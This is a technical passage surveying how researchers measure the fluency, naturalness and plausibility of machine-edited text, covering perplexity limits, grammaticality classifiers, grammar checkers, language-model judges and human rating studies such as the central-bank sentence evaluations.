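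The paper's other measurements suggest that repetition may be part of the cause. Mistral's rewrites averaged 78 words, and the human passages averaged 51. Lexical diversity, usually the share of words that are distinct, was 0.51 for the rewrites and 0.78 for the human passages. Multiplying these averages gives about 40 distinct words for each, so the extra 27 words in the rewrites seem to have added almost no new vocabulary. Paneru didn't ask readers to compare the passages, so we don't know how unnatural the rewrites would have seemed to them.

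### A check with two limits

The remedy is to set both a lower and an upper limit on the score, and to take both from human writing. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) developed a test of this kind for images in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They wanted to explain why a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. An upper limit on the loss can't catch the house numbers, because their loss is too low. The test measures how far a batch's average loss is from the training average, in either direction, and flags the batch if the distance is larger than in 99% of batches resampled from genuine images that the model hadn't seen in training.

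For edited text, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect unedited human texts from the same domain, of about the same length as the edits.
2. Prepare them in the same way as the edits and score them with the same model.
3. Find the range that contains the middle 95% of their perplexities.
4. Flag every edit below or above that range.
5. Flag every edit whose perplexity ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

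In the invented example below, the middle 95% of human reviews have perplexities from 20 to 125, with a median of 50. The limits for the ratio are 0.67 and 1.5. In practice, it would be better to base those limits on the ratios for careful human edits of the same kind.

| What the edit did | Original | Edit | Ratio | Human range | Ratio limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a phrase many times | 60 | 9 | 0.15 | too low | too low |
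| Replaced unusual details with stock phrases | 90 | 36 | 0.40 | passes | too low |
| Left a broken sentence | 45 | 160 | 3.56 | too high | too high |
| Changed one word cleanly | 50 | 54 | 1.08 | passes | passes |
| Corrected the spelling but broke a phrase | 110 | 108 | 0.98 | passes | passes |

The second row shows why the ratio is useful in addition to the range. A perplexity of 36 is ordinary for a review but a large drop for this one. A flag is a reason to read the edit rather than delete it automatically, because automatic deletion can bias the estimated effect. The range is set so that about 5% of human texts fall outside it.

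Comparing whole sets of texts can reveal a shift that is too small to notice in one text. LLaMA-2's IMDB edits had an average perplexity 21% below the crowdworkers'. If the perplexity of every review in the invented example fell by 21%, only about 7% of reviews would fall below the lower limit of 20, compared with 2.5% before (assuming the logarithms of the perplexities follow a bell curve). Almost all the over-smooth edits would pass individually, but the shift in the average would be clear over several hundred reviews. Nalisnick and colleagues also found larger batches easier to classify, with their test flagging 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten.

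### Why a ratio near 1 is a better target, and still weak evidence

A method that minimises perplexity can improve its score by cutting unusual details or repeating itself. A target of 1 removes that incentive because it penalises edits that are either more or less predictable than the original. It also preserves some of the original's individual character, which matters when the edit should change only one concept.

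But the easiest way to get a ratio of exactly 1 is to leave the text unchanged. Errors can also cancel out, as in the last row of the table. And a good edit won't always have a ratio of 1, because some concepts make a text more or less probable however well the editor writes.

The result also depends on the scoring model. Ross and colleagues scored MiCE's edits with T5 and found them slightly more predictable than the originals. CEval used GPT-2 and found that MiCE's edited reviews had a perplexity 19% higher than the crowdworkers' edited reviews.

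Even an exact match with human perplexity is a weak requirement, because very different sequences can have the same average loss. In the coin example, 90 heads followed by 10 tails has exactly the expected loss of 0.325, but few people would believe it came from ordinary flips. Similarly, a text can have a normal perplexity of about 40 when 60% of its tokens belong to a loop and have a loss of 0.5, and the other 40% are garbled and have a loss of 8.5. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same limit with images. For one model trained on pictures of clothing, the losses on pictures of letters almost exactly matched those on clothing, and the test flagged only about 1% of the batches of letters.

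Some systems in studies of rewriting and editing came close to human text in perplexity but not on other measures. Of Paneru's three models, the one with the perplexity closest to human text, at 26.7, was a small model that he had trained for only ten steps to check that his software worked. Its output had a grade level of 14.0 on a standard readability formula, compared with 11.5 for the human passages. In CEval, CREST came closest of the automatic methods to the crowdworkers' perplexity on IMDB, but ChatGPT gave it the lowest quality scores.

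## Grammaticality classifiers, grammar checkers and language-model judges

A text can have normal perplexity and still read badly, so some researchers look for errors more directly. They use classifiers trained on linguists' example sentences, grammar checkers that apply written rules, or language models prompted to grade the text.

### Classifiers trained on linguists' examples

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, or CoLA, is a common training set for English. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman took its 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including syntax textbooks (*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, 2018). Linguists write such examples to show what a grammar allows, often in nearly identical pairs, such as the acceptable "Betsy buttered the toast" and the unacceptable "Betsy buttered at the toast". Most labels are the original authors' judgements, and 70.5% of the sentences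 are labelled acceptable.

To build a classifier, researchers take a pretrained model such as BERT and add a small output layer that gives the probability $q$ that a sentence is acceptable. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, where $y$ is 1 for an acceptable sentence and 0 for an unacceptable one:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[y\log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\right]$$

If the classifier gives a sentence a probability $q$ of 0.9 of being acceptable, the loss is 0.11 if the sentence is acceptable and 2.30 if it isn't. Training is short. For example, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) used six passes through the data in batches of 32 sentences. After training, a sentence usually passes if $q$ is above 0.5, and the fluency score for a set of edits is the percentage that pass.

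Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a classifier that accepts everything is right about 70% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels. It runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for unrelated labels. Imagine 100 sentences, 70 of them acceptable, and a classifier that passes 60 of the good ones and 15 of the 30 bad ones:

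$$\text{MCC} = \frac{60 \times 15 - 15 \times 10}{\sqrt{75 \times 70 \times 30 \times 25}} = 0.38$$

Its accuracy is 75%, which sounds respectable for a screen that lets half the bad sentences through.

People don't fully agree with the labels either. Five linguistics PhD students judged 200 CoLA sentences and matched the published labels 86% of the time on average. Even their majority vote contradicted 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute a small part of the disagreement to scanning errors and the rest to missing context or dialect differences.

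Warstadt and colleagues kept six of their 23 source publications out of the training data to test whether classifiers learn more than the habits of particular publications. Their best model, which predates BERT, had an MCC of 0.34 on sentences from publications in the training data and 0.28 on sentences from the six held-out publications. The BERT classifier in *RoMe* (2022), a metric for machine-written text, was right on 80.6% of the held-out sentences. Labelling every one of them acceptable would have been right about 69% of the time.

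Those sentences still come from linguists. In *RuCoLA*, Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues (2022) ran a Russian-language test closer to screening edits. They trained classifiers on linguists' examples and tested them on sentences produced by translation and paraphrasing programs.

| Method | Linguists' sentences: accuracy | MCC | Machine-written sentences: accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
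| People | 83.6% | 0.57 | 84.6% | 0.67 |
| Best classifier (a Russian RoBERTa) | 83.5% | 0.53 | 79.3% | 0.53 |
| Pass mark on a language model's probability | 59.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.30 |
| Accepting everything | 74.4% | 0 | 64.6% | 0 |

The classifier's MCC was about the same on machine-written text as on the linguists' examples it was trained for, so its training did transfer. But people found the machine-written text easier to judge, so the classifier, which had nearly matched them on the linguists' examples, fell well behind them on the kind of text that a screen has to handle.

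### Absurd sentences that pass and ordinary ones that fail

CoLA covers errors of word form and word order, and some errors of meaning, such as "Kim persuaded it to rain". Warstadt and colleagues excluded sentences that are odd only because of what readers know about the world, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour". Training on CoLA therefore gives a classifier little basis for rejecting a review that praises a restaurant's underwater car park, or Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical. Mikhailov and colleagues added a category for nonsense and pointless repetition because text generators often produce both.

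A classifier that takes one sentence at a time also can't detect a contradiction between sentences. If an edit changes "The soup was cold" to "The soup was hot" but leaves "I sent it back because it was cold" unchanged, the classifier accepts both sentences.

The opposite error, rejecting acceptable text, is common too. Warstadt and colleagues completed any fragments they found, so every CoLA example is a full sentence. Headlines and many reviews aren't full sentences. For example, the toy review from *CEBaB*, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", has no verb.

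In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) surveyed 23 papers on changing the style of a text. Ten of the papers measured fluency, and nine of those used perplexity. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer instead used a RoBERTa classifier trained on CoLA, because perplexity has no upper limit and can be low for unnatural sentences made of common words. The table shows how many human-written sentences passed this classifier before and after their system rewrote them in the other style.

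| Styles | Unedited human sentences | Rewritten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and informal English | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Shakespeare and modern versions | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| Shakespeare and tweets | 69.2% | 81.1% |

Krishna and colleagues take the high pass rates for human reference sentences as confirmation that the classifier is valid. For screening edits, the failures matter more. If 11.6% of ordinary sentences fail and the failures are independent, every sentence would pass in only 29% of ten-sentence reviews. For the mixture of Shakespeare and tweets, the figure would be under 3%.

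The rewrites passed more often than the human originals in every row, but they weren't necessarily better written. Annotators also checked the rewrites that converted text between formal and informal English. They found about a quarter of those that had the right style and kept the meaning ungrammatical, while the classifier failed only a tenth of all the rewrites.

The evidence on dialect is more reassuring. Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*, used rules to rewrite CoLA sentences in African American Vernacular English, so that "She studies linguistics" would become "She study linguistics". For every rule they checked, speakers of the dialect approved more than 90% of the changes by majority vote. A RoBERTa classifier trained on standard English had an MCC of 0.563 on the original sentences and 0.556 on the rewritten ones. However, the rule that removes verb endings changed only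 17% of the sentences, so most of them didn't test whether the classifier treats a missing ending as an error. Ziems and colleagues also didn't collect a version of CoLA written by dialect speakers, because it is unclear how to translate an ungrammatical sentence into ungrammatical dialect.

### Counting the errors an edit adds

A grammar checker returns a list of errors instead of a probability. Researchers often use LanguageTool, a free proofreading program. According to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), it has thousands of hand-written rules for English, statistics for unusual word sequences, and a perplexity check for commonly confused words.

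The total number of errors mostly reflects the original. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) examined reviews in which people or programs had replaced words to fool a sentiment classifier. The edited reviews averaged between 11 and 15 errors, depending on who or what had edited them, even though the count excluded capitalisation. A limit of five errors would reject most such reviews, however careful the edit. It makes more sense to count the errors that the edit added:

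$$\text{added errors} = e(\tilde{x}) - e(x)$$

Here $e$ is the number of errors the checker finds. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* applied this comparison to two programs that replace words to fool classifiers. The error count rose in 50% of the texts edited by TextFooler and in 32% of those edited by GeneticAttack.

Subtracting the original text's error count from the edited text's can hide damage. An edit that corrects two spelling mistakes and breaks one verb scores −1, which looks like an improvement. Listing the errors that appear only in the edited version avoids this problem. With classifiers, it would similarly help to count only the sentences that passed before the edit and fail after it, so that fragments already in the original review don't count against the edit.

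The grammar checker LanguageTool misses many errors. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) took news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed the verbs to forms that always made the sentence ungrammatical. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors per text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people found grammar errors in 38.9% of edited texts, and LanguageTool found them in 17.7%.

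Extra flags aren't always evidence of a worse edit. In the 2021 comparison, LanguageTool's count rose in 34.7% of the reviews when people replaced the words, and in 22.4% for the automatic method with the lowest rate. The counts alone don't show whether the human edits contained more errors or the checker flagged harmless informal wording.

### Why two versions of a sentence are easier to judge than one

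Linguists have long disagreed about how grammaticality relates to probability. Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin, whose 2017 comparison included SLOR, argue that acceptability is a matter of degree and that probability can predict it. In one of their experiments, described in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), they damaged English sentences by machine-translating them into another language and back, then asked crowdworkers to rate the results. The spread of ratings resembled that of body-weight ratings, not that of judgements of whether a number is odd or even.

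Hu and colleagues, who hold that a sentence's probability also depends on what it says, turn this view into a simple model. In it, a writer first picks a message $m$ and then puts it into words, usually correctly. A correct sentence is therefore about as probable as its message, and a faulty version is less probable by the cost $c$ of making that error:

$$\log P(\text{correct}) \approx \log P(m) \qquad \log P(\text{faulty}) \approx \log P(m) - c$$

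Two sentences that express the same message and differ by one error form a minimal pair. Subtracting one sentence's log-probability from the other's cancels the message's contribution and leaves $c$. When the messages differ, their contributions don't cancel, so the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" can score higher than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

Applied to an edit that changes the message from $m$ to $\tilde{m}$ and adds $d$ errors of equal cost, the same reasoning gives:

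$$\log P(\tilde{x}) - \log P(x) \approx \left[\log P(\tilde{m}) - \log P(m)\right] - cd$$

A screen is supposed to measure the last term but can only measure the sum. All the numbers in the table below are invented, and each error carries a penalty of 6.

| Edit | Change due to the message | Errors added | Total change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept, one error | 0 | 1 | −6 |
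| Commoner message, one error | +4 | 1 | −2 |
| Rarer message, no errors | −8 | 0 | −8 |

A screen that rejects any edit whose score falls by more than 5 classifies only the first of the three edits correctly. An edit and its original resemble a minimal pair only when the edit preserves the meaning, as a change of spelling or tone might.

The linguists Evelina Leivada, Fritz Günther and Vittoria Dentella have objected that if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, since people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. Hu and colleagues reply that their model predicts the lack of a threshold, because messages vary so much in probability. The two sides disagree about what language models have learned, but they agree that a single threshold works poorly, and the Russian results support this. Mikhailov and colleagues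 fitted the best threshold they could to a language model's length-adjusted probabilities. It was right less often than accepting every sentence, though its MCC was above zero.

Warstadt and colleagues suggest that people, too, find it easier to choose between two versions of a sentence than to judge one on its own. Their annotators disagreed with published judgements more than those in an earlier study, which had asked people to make that choice.

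Language models' score of about 80% correct on matched pairs comes largely from sentences that programs generated from templates. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the largest established set, BLiMP, for repetitive structures and implausible meanings. Accuracy on pairs of real review sentences could differ.

Researchers can build a proper pair from the edited text by correcting its language without changing what it says. They then compare the probabilities that the scoring model assigns to the two versions. If the corrected version is much more probable, this suggests that the edit contained an error, however unusual its message. Correcting every edit by hand would defeat the purpose of an automatic screen, but a few hundred corrections would show how often an editing method introduces language errors.

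### Language models as judges

A language model needs only a prompt to act as a judge. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges usually grade one text at a time, choose between two, or rank a longer list. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) prints a typical prompt for choosing between two texts. It instructs GPT-4o-mini to decide which text has better fluency, grammar and readability, give a short explanation, and ignore the order of the texts. The last line of the answer must be A, B, or C for a tie. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the fluency and coherence of individual Romanian stories from 0 to 100.

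A language-model judge can read a whole review, so it could notice a contradiction such as hot soup being sent back for being cold. The prompt has to ask about contradictions, since a review can contradict itself and still be grammatical. Even a clear question doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may give the grammatical version of a sentence a higher probability and still answer wrongly when asked which sentences are grammatical. Answering also requires understanding the word "grammatical" and the task.

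Researchers validate a judge by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the same texts, sometimes on a small sample. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) checked its judge on 60 pairs of texts, which one of the paper's authors rated for fluency from 1 to 5. The rater couldn't see which system had written each text, but one person's ratings don't show how much people would disagree.

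*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) has the most relevant figures because it includes edits that change a text's sentiment. The table gives the correlation between each score and human fluency ratings, for sentiment edits and for edits that remove toxic language.

| Score | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Toxicity, English | Toxicity, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
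| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Llama | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best of the three on sentiment edits, though a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only 18% of the variation in people's ratings. Its advantage mostly disappeared on toxic language. Newer models may do better, but the drop between the two kinds of edit shows that a judge needs to be validated on the concept under study. Repeating the prompt to check that the scores are consistent is not a substitute, because consistent scores can still disagree with people's ratings. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

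Judges may also mark down dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six language models choose a continuation for "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room", although the second fits the speaker's dialect better. The task was to choose a continuation, not to grade text, but a judge with the same tendency would give an edit lower marks for keeping the original's dialect.

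When a language model writes the edits, a language-model judge may favour them because they are machine-written, which was also a concern with ChatGPT's marks in CEval. The best recent evidence concerns a narrower bias, judges' preference for their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models graded coding and health answers against lists of criteria. The paper reports a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own answers. Judges might do this because they favour any text that is predictable to them, so the paper compared answers of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was still 1.48 for coding, but only 1.03 for health. Predictability therefore doesn't explain all of the bias, at least for coding.

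None of this evidence concerns fluency scores for edited reviews, but it is still a good reason not to let a model grade its own edits. Switching to another company's model may not be enough, because *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also cites work that links the bias to familiar-sounding text in general. A safer check is to mix careful human edits into the set and see whether the judge scores them lower than human readers do.

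### Do several tools catch more than one?

If three tools each caught 60% of bad edits, rejecting an edit whenever any tool flagged it would catch 94% of them if the tools' misses were independent, but only 60% if they all missed the same edits. The rule also increases false alarms. If each tool rejected 10% of good edits, the three together would reject about 27% if their mistakes were independent, and up to 30% if those mistakes never overlapped.

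Panels of language-model judges overlap heavily. Researchers express this as the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, it is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, and about half of these shared mistakes were false reports of a contradiction. A panel asked to look for contradictions in edited reviews might therefore agree on some that aren't there.

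*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and found that varying the model family or prompt style didn't remove their shared errors. Variation can still reduce them. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product labels, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel's 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Adding a second model family is therefore more useful than adding a second prompt.

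These panels labelled products, compared answers or classified sentence pairs, so the exact figures may not carry over to fluency. Tools of different kinds should overlap less than judges do, since a list of grammar rules and a prompted model work differently. But they aren't fully independent, because LanguageTool uses perplexity for some of its checks. A classifier and a checker that both test for standard grammar will also tend to reject the same dialect sentences, and both will miss contradictions within a review.

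A researcher can measure how much the tools overlap in the faults they catch by planting known faults in good edits. If a classifier catches 60 of 100 planted faults and a grammar checker catches 30, including 27 that the classifier also caught, the checker adds three. A language-model judge that catches 50, including 25 that the classifier missed, adds 25. Running the same tools on unedited human text from the same source shows how many good edits each added tool would wrongly reject.

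## What human naturalness ratings measure

Researchers usually validate automatic checks by comparing them with human ratings. But the ratings depend on what the raters had to do, how the researchers defined the quality being rated, and how much the texts differed.

### Scores, comparisons and guesses

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) covers 165 papers on text generation published from 2000 to 2019. Those papers contain 478 human evaluations. Raters scored one text at a time in 207 of them and compared or ranked several texts in 72.

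Scores usually run from 1 to 5. *LingGen* (2024) asks raters how easy and natural a text is to read and gives them an example for each score. Its example of a 3 begins "After she finish her work, she decide to walk". Without such examples, a strict rater's 3 may be a lenient rater's 4. Average scores from the same raters can show which of several editing methods produces the text that reads best, but judging whether that method is good enough also requires their scores for unedited texts.

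A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how much raters of the same text disagree, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree if someone shuffled the ratings among the texts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two raters label edits natural or unnatural and agree on 90% of them. If half of the labels are "natural", shuffled labels would differ 50% of the time, so alpha is 0.80. If 90% of the labels are "natural", shuffled labels would differ only 18% of the time, and alpha drops to 0.44. Alpha therefore tends to be low when nearly all texts are acceptable.

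In a comparison, raters see two or more edits of the same original and choose or rank them, so how strict each rater is matters less. For a pair of edits, researchers can report how often two raters prefer the same one, which would be 50% by chance if there are no ties. The result shows which edit is better, but both may be bad.

In a third design, raters judge whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 780 US crowdworkers five passages each, taken from stories, news articles or recipes. They rated each one on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-3, alpha was at most 0.05, so they barely agreed on which passages seemed machine-written.

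Accuracy near 50% could mean that the machine's text was as good as the human text, or that the raters looked for the wrong things. Their explanations suggest the second was at least partly true. They commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content, and cited the same features as evidence for opposite answers. Three practice rounds with feedback raised accuracy only to 55%.

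Both models are now old, and the passages weren't edits, so the exact percentages may not apply to current editing methods. The study still shows why this design needs a baseline. In the GPT-3 groups, raters called about 65% of the passages human, although only half were. If raters judge 65% of an editor's texts as probably human, that figure means little without the same figure for unedited texts.

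### One word, many definitions

Howcroft and colleagues found 204 names for the qualities that raters judged in 478 evaluations, and reduced them to 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" had 15 meanings and "naturalness" had six. Some papers used "fluency" to mean grammar alone, and others used it to mean readability or how human a text seemed. The papers didn't define the quality being judged in 279 of the evaluations, and didn't print the question that raters answered in 311.

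The count of 15 is approximate, because Howcroft and colleagues often had to infer what a paper had measured. When they tested how well they agreed on these inferences, alpha was at most 0.25.

Definitions of fluency still vary. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports that raters of machine translations almost never received a proper definition of fluency. In *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a fluent text must avoid phrasing that suggests a machine or a non-native speaker, a requirement closer to naturalness. The fluency scale in *MENLO* (2025) also covers logical flow and wordiness.

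The term "plausibility" is no clearer. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) describes one earlier study that asked about plausibility "mainly in terms of grammar and comprehension". Another asked only whether the edited text was a film review.

The invented restaurant reviews below show how the three qualities can differ.

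| Edited review | Fluency | Naturalness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was hot, so I sent it back for being cold." | High | Low | Low |
| "teh soup was hot and the waiter was lovley" | Low | High | High |
| "The soup, served at an optimal temperature, merits commendation." | High | Low | High |

If researchers simply ask how good each text is, raters could reasonably put these three in any order.

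### Central-bank sentences

Dobiczek and colleagues compared automatic scores with the judgements of both ordinary readers and experts. Their texts came from speeches, meeting minutes and press conferences of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest-rate policy in the United States. A RoBERTa classifier labelled each sentence hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. Three generators then tried to change the label:

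- **Polyjuice**, the fine-tuned GPT-2 described earlier, edits the sentence without using the classifier.
- **PPLM** steers GPT-2 towards the target label while keeping the text probable under GPT-2.
- **RELITC** masks the words that matter most to the classifier and fills the gaps one at a time.

Each generator produced several edits of a sentence. The researchers kept the edit that the classifier assigned to the target label with the highest confidence, or a random edit if none received that label.

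Native English speakers from the United Kingdom and the United States rated the edits of 100 sentences for fluency from 1 to 5. Each edit received five ratings, for 1,500 in total. The raters used a definition of fluency that covered grammar, spelling, the normal use of terms and names, capital letters and unfinished sentences.

Central-bank employees then rated the edits of five of these sentences for fluency and plausibility. To be plausible, an edit had to resemble real texts from the field, express the target stance, and make sense in context.

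| | PPLM | Polyjuice | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 37 | 91 | 101 |
| Perplexity ratio | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| Edit distance (lower means fewer changes) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Reached the target label | 51% | 34% | 74% |
| Lay fluency, 100 sentences | 2.86 | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Lay fluency, the experts' five sentences | 2.48 | 3.44 | 3.96 |
| Expert fluency, five sentences | 2.26 | 3.45 | 3.90 |
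| Expert plausibility, five sentences | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.12 |

PPLM has by far the lowest perplexity and the lowest fluency rating, while RELITC has the highest of both. RELITC's fluency rating is only 0.03 above Polyjuice's, well within sampling error, but PPLM's is clearly below both. The order of the three generators by perplexity was the same under two other scoring models. One of these had further training on financial text, so a mismatch between GPT-2 and the domain is unlikely to explain the result.

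The experts' main complaint about PPLM was that it left sentences unfinished. It stops after a fixed number of tokens, and one of its edits ends "during his first 100". Perplexity is calculated only on the tokens that are present, so it doesn't penalize the missing ending, but the raters had instructions to mark it down. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) told its raters to ignore an incomplete final sentence. PPLM might have scored better under that rule.

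### How strong the correlations are

Across individual edits, perplexity had a correlation of −0.06 with lay fluency ratings (p = 0.2). If perplexity tracked fluency well, the correlation would be strongly negative. Edit distance correlated more strongly with the ratings, at −0.21 (p = 0.0002), but accounted for only about 4% of their variation.

Inconsistent raters weaken any correlation, and the paper doesn't report how well its raters agreed. But even if real differences between texts accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the average ratings, correcting for the noise would only change the correlation from −0.06 to −0.12. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) released the raw ratings in *Software and data underlying the publication*, so other researchers can calculate the agreement.

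A bigger difficulty is that these correlations mix edits from three generators. The overall covariance has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}_{\text{all edits}} = \text{Cov}_{\text{within generators}} + \text{Cov}_{\text{between generators}}$$

Perplexity and fluency are positively related across generators, because PPLM is lowest on both. Their overall correlation is slightly negative, so the correlation within generators must be more negative. The published averages and standard deviations suggest it is roughly −0.15. Perplexity may therefore be weakly related to fluency in the expected direction, but comparing generators hides this.

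The same calculation for edit distance suggests that nearly all of the −0.21 comes from differences between generators, mainly PPLM's heavy rewriting, so that figure is poor evidence that the smaller of two edits by the same generator will read better. Both estimates are rough because the standard deviations describe the whole test set rather than the 100 sentences people rated.

### Fluent sentences that experts find implausible

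The experts gave RELITC 3.90 for fluency but only 2.12 for plausibility. In one sentence, RELITC changed "the expansion in economic activity is still robust" to "the impact of the response is still robust". The new version is grammatical, but one expert wrote that its vagueness made the message hard to extract. The experts also mentioned specialist terms that RELITC used incorrectly or in ways that contradicted the rest of the sentence.

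Polyjuice had the highest plausibility rating, although it produced errors such as "the information was not suggests". Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that a generator that avoids specialist words may be safer in a specialist field, because it has fewer chances to misuse them.

Lay and expert fluency ratings differed by at most 0.22 on the five shared sentences, so ordinary readers may be adequate judges of fluency even in specialist text. The lay readers didn't rate plausibility, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed the misused terms. The experts didn't always agree with each other. One thought a PPLM edit sounded dovish, while another thought it was no more dovish than the original.

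Five sentences are too few to rank the generators reliably on plausibility. They also weren't typical, at least for RELITC, whose lay fluency rating was 3.96 on those five and 3.43 on all 100. All the sentences came from a single dataset, and the paper gives no ratings for the unedited ones, so it is unclear how far any generator fell short of human writing. Dobiczek and colleagues also tried GPT-4o on 25 sentences. It reached the target label 88% of the time, and its edits seemed best to them. No raters judged those edits, so the human results apply only to older editing methods.

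### Why agreement is higher in some studies

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, found that human and automatic rankings matched. They introduced CLOSS, one of the word-swapping methods in McAleese and Keane's comparison. Eight people ranked edits of 100 short film reviews by grammatical correctness, with ties allowed. The edits came from CLOSS, HotFlip and BERT-Attack, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT. Two of the eight ranked each set of edits and agreed on 75.4% of the pairwise comparisons.

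| Method | Average human rank (1 is best) | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 1.54 | 98.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 1.68 | 120 |
| HotFlip | 2.50 | 129 |

Both columns put the three methods in the same order, but that would happen by chance one time in six. People saw little difference between CLOSS and BERT-Attack and a large one between BERT-Attack and HotFlip, while the perplexity gap is larger between CLOSS and BERT-Attack. The perplexities also come from a larger set of reviews than the human ranks. Pope and Fern report a statistically significant difference in human rank only between CLOSS and HotFlip.

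Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021), in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*, obtained much stronger agreement between raters, with an alpha of 0.84. They asked 196 native English speakers which of two edited tweets, film reviews or reading-comprehension sentences was more natural, meaning more likely to have come from a person. Their method, CounterfactualGAN, won 51% to 84% of comparisons with each of four other methods, depending on the dataset. They report no perplexity or other automatic fluency score, so the study doesn't show whether such a score would have agreed with the raters.

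Both studies included methods that can produce obviously damaged text. One of the methods compared with CounterfactualGAN only deletes words, and it turned "the movie has lots of dancing and fabulous music" into "movie lots and music". HotFlip, one of the methods compared with CLOSS, doesn't take readability into account.

A simple model shows how much such texts can raise agreement. Suppose each rater perceives a text's quality with some random error, and two texts differ in quality by $d$ times the standard deviation of that error. A rater prefers the better text with probability $P = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two raters agree with probability $P^2 + (1-P)^2$.

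| Difference in quality, $d$ | A rater prefers the better text | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (both acceptable) | 56% | 51% |
| 1 (one noticeably better) | 76% | 64% |
| 3 (one broken) | 98% | 97% |

In Pope and Fern's study, raters could have been equally careful throughout but agreed on only half of the comparisons between CLOSS and BERT-Attack and 88% of those involving HotFlip. Overall agreement would still have been about 75%. This is only a possibility, because the paper doesn't give separate agreement figures for these comparisons.

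An automatic score also looks better when the test set includes broken text, because even a crude score can separate it from good text. Modern language models rarely write anything as broken as "movie lots and music", so a screen for their edits has to distinguish between texts that are all fairly good. Researchers should validate the screen on such texts, and on several edits by the same method.

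### What raters can't see

Robeer and colleagues define a realistic edit as one that is indistinguishable from the texts in a dataset, but they asked raters which text a person was more likely to have written. Raters can answer that question from experience, but they haven't seen the dataset that the definition refers to.

A central-bank employee can tell whether a sentence sounds like committee minutes, but not how often each phrase appeared with each label in the classifier's 1,984 training sentences. If nine in ten training sentences containing "robust" were labeled hawkish, the classifier might treat the word as a sign of a hawkish stance even in RELITC's vague sentence about "the impact of the response".

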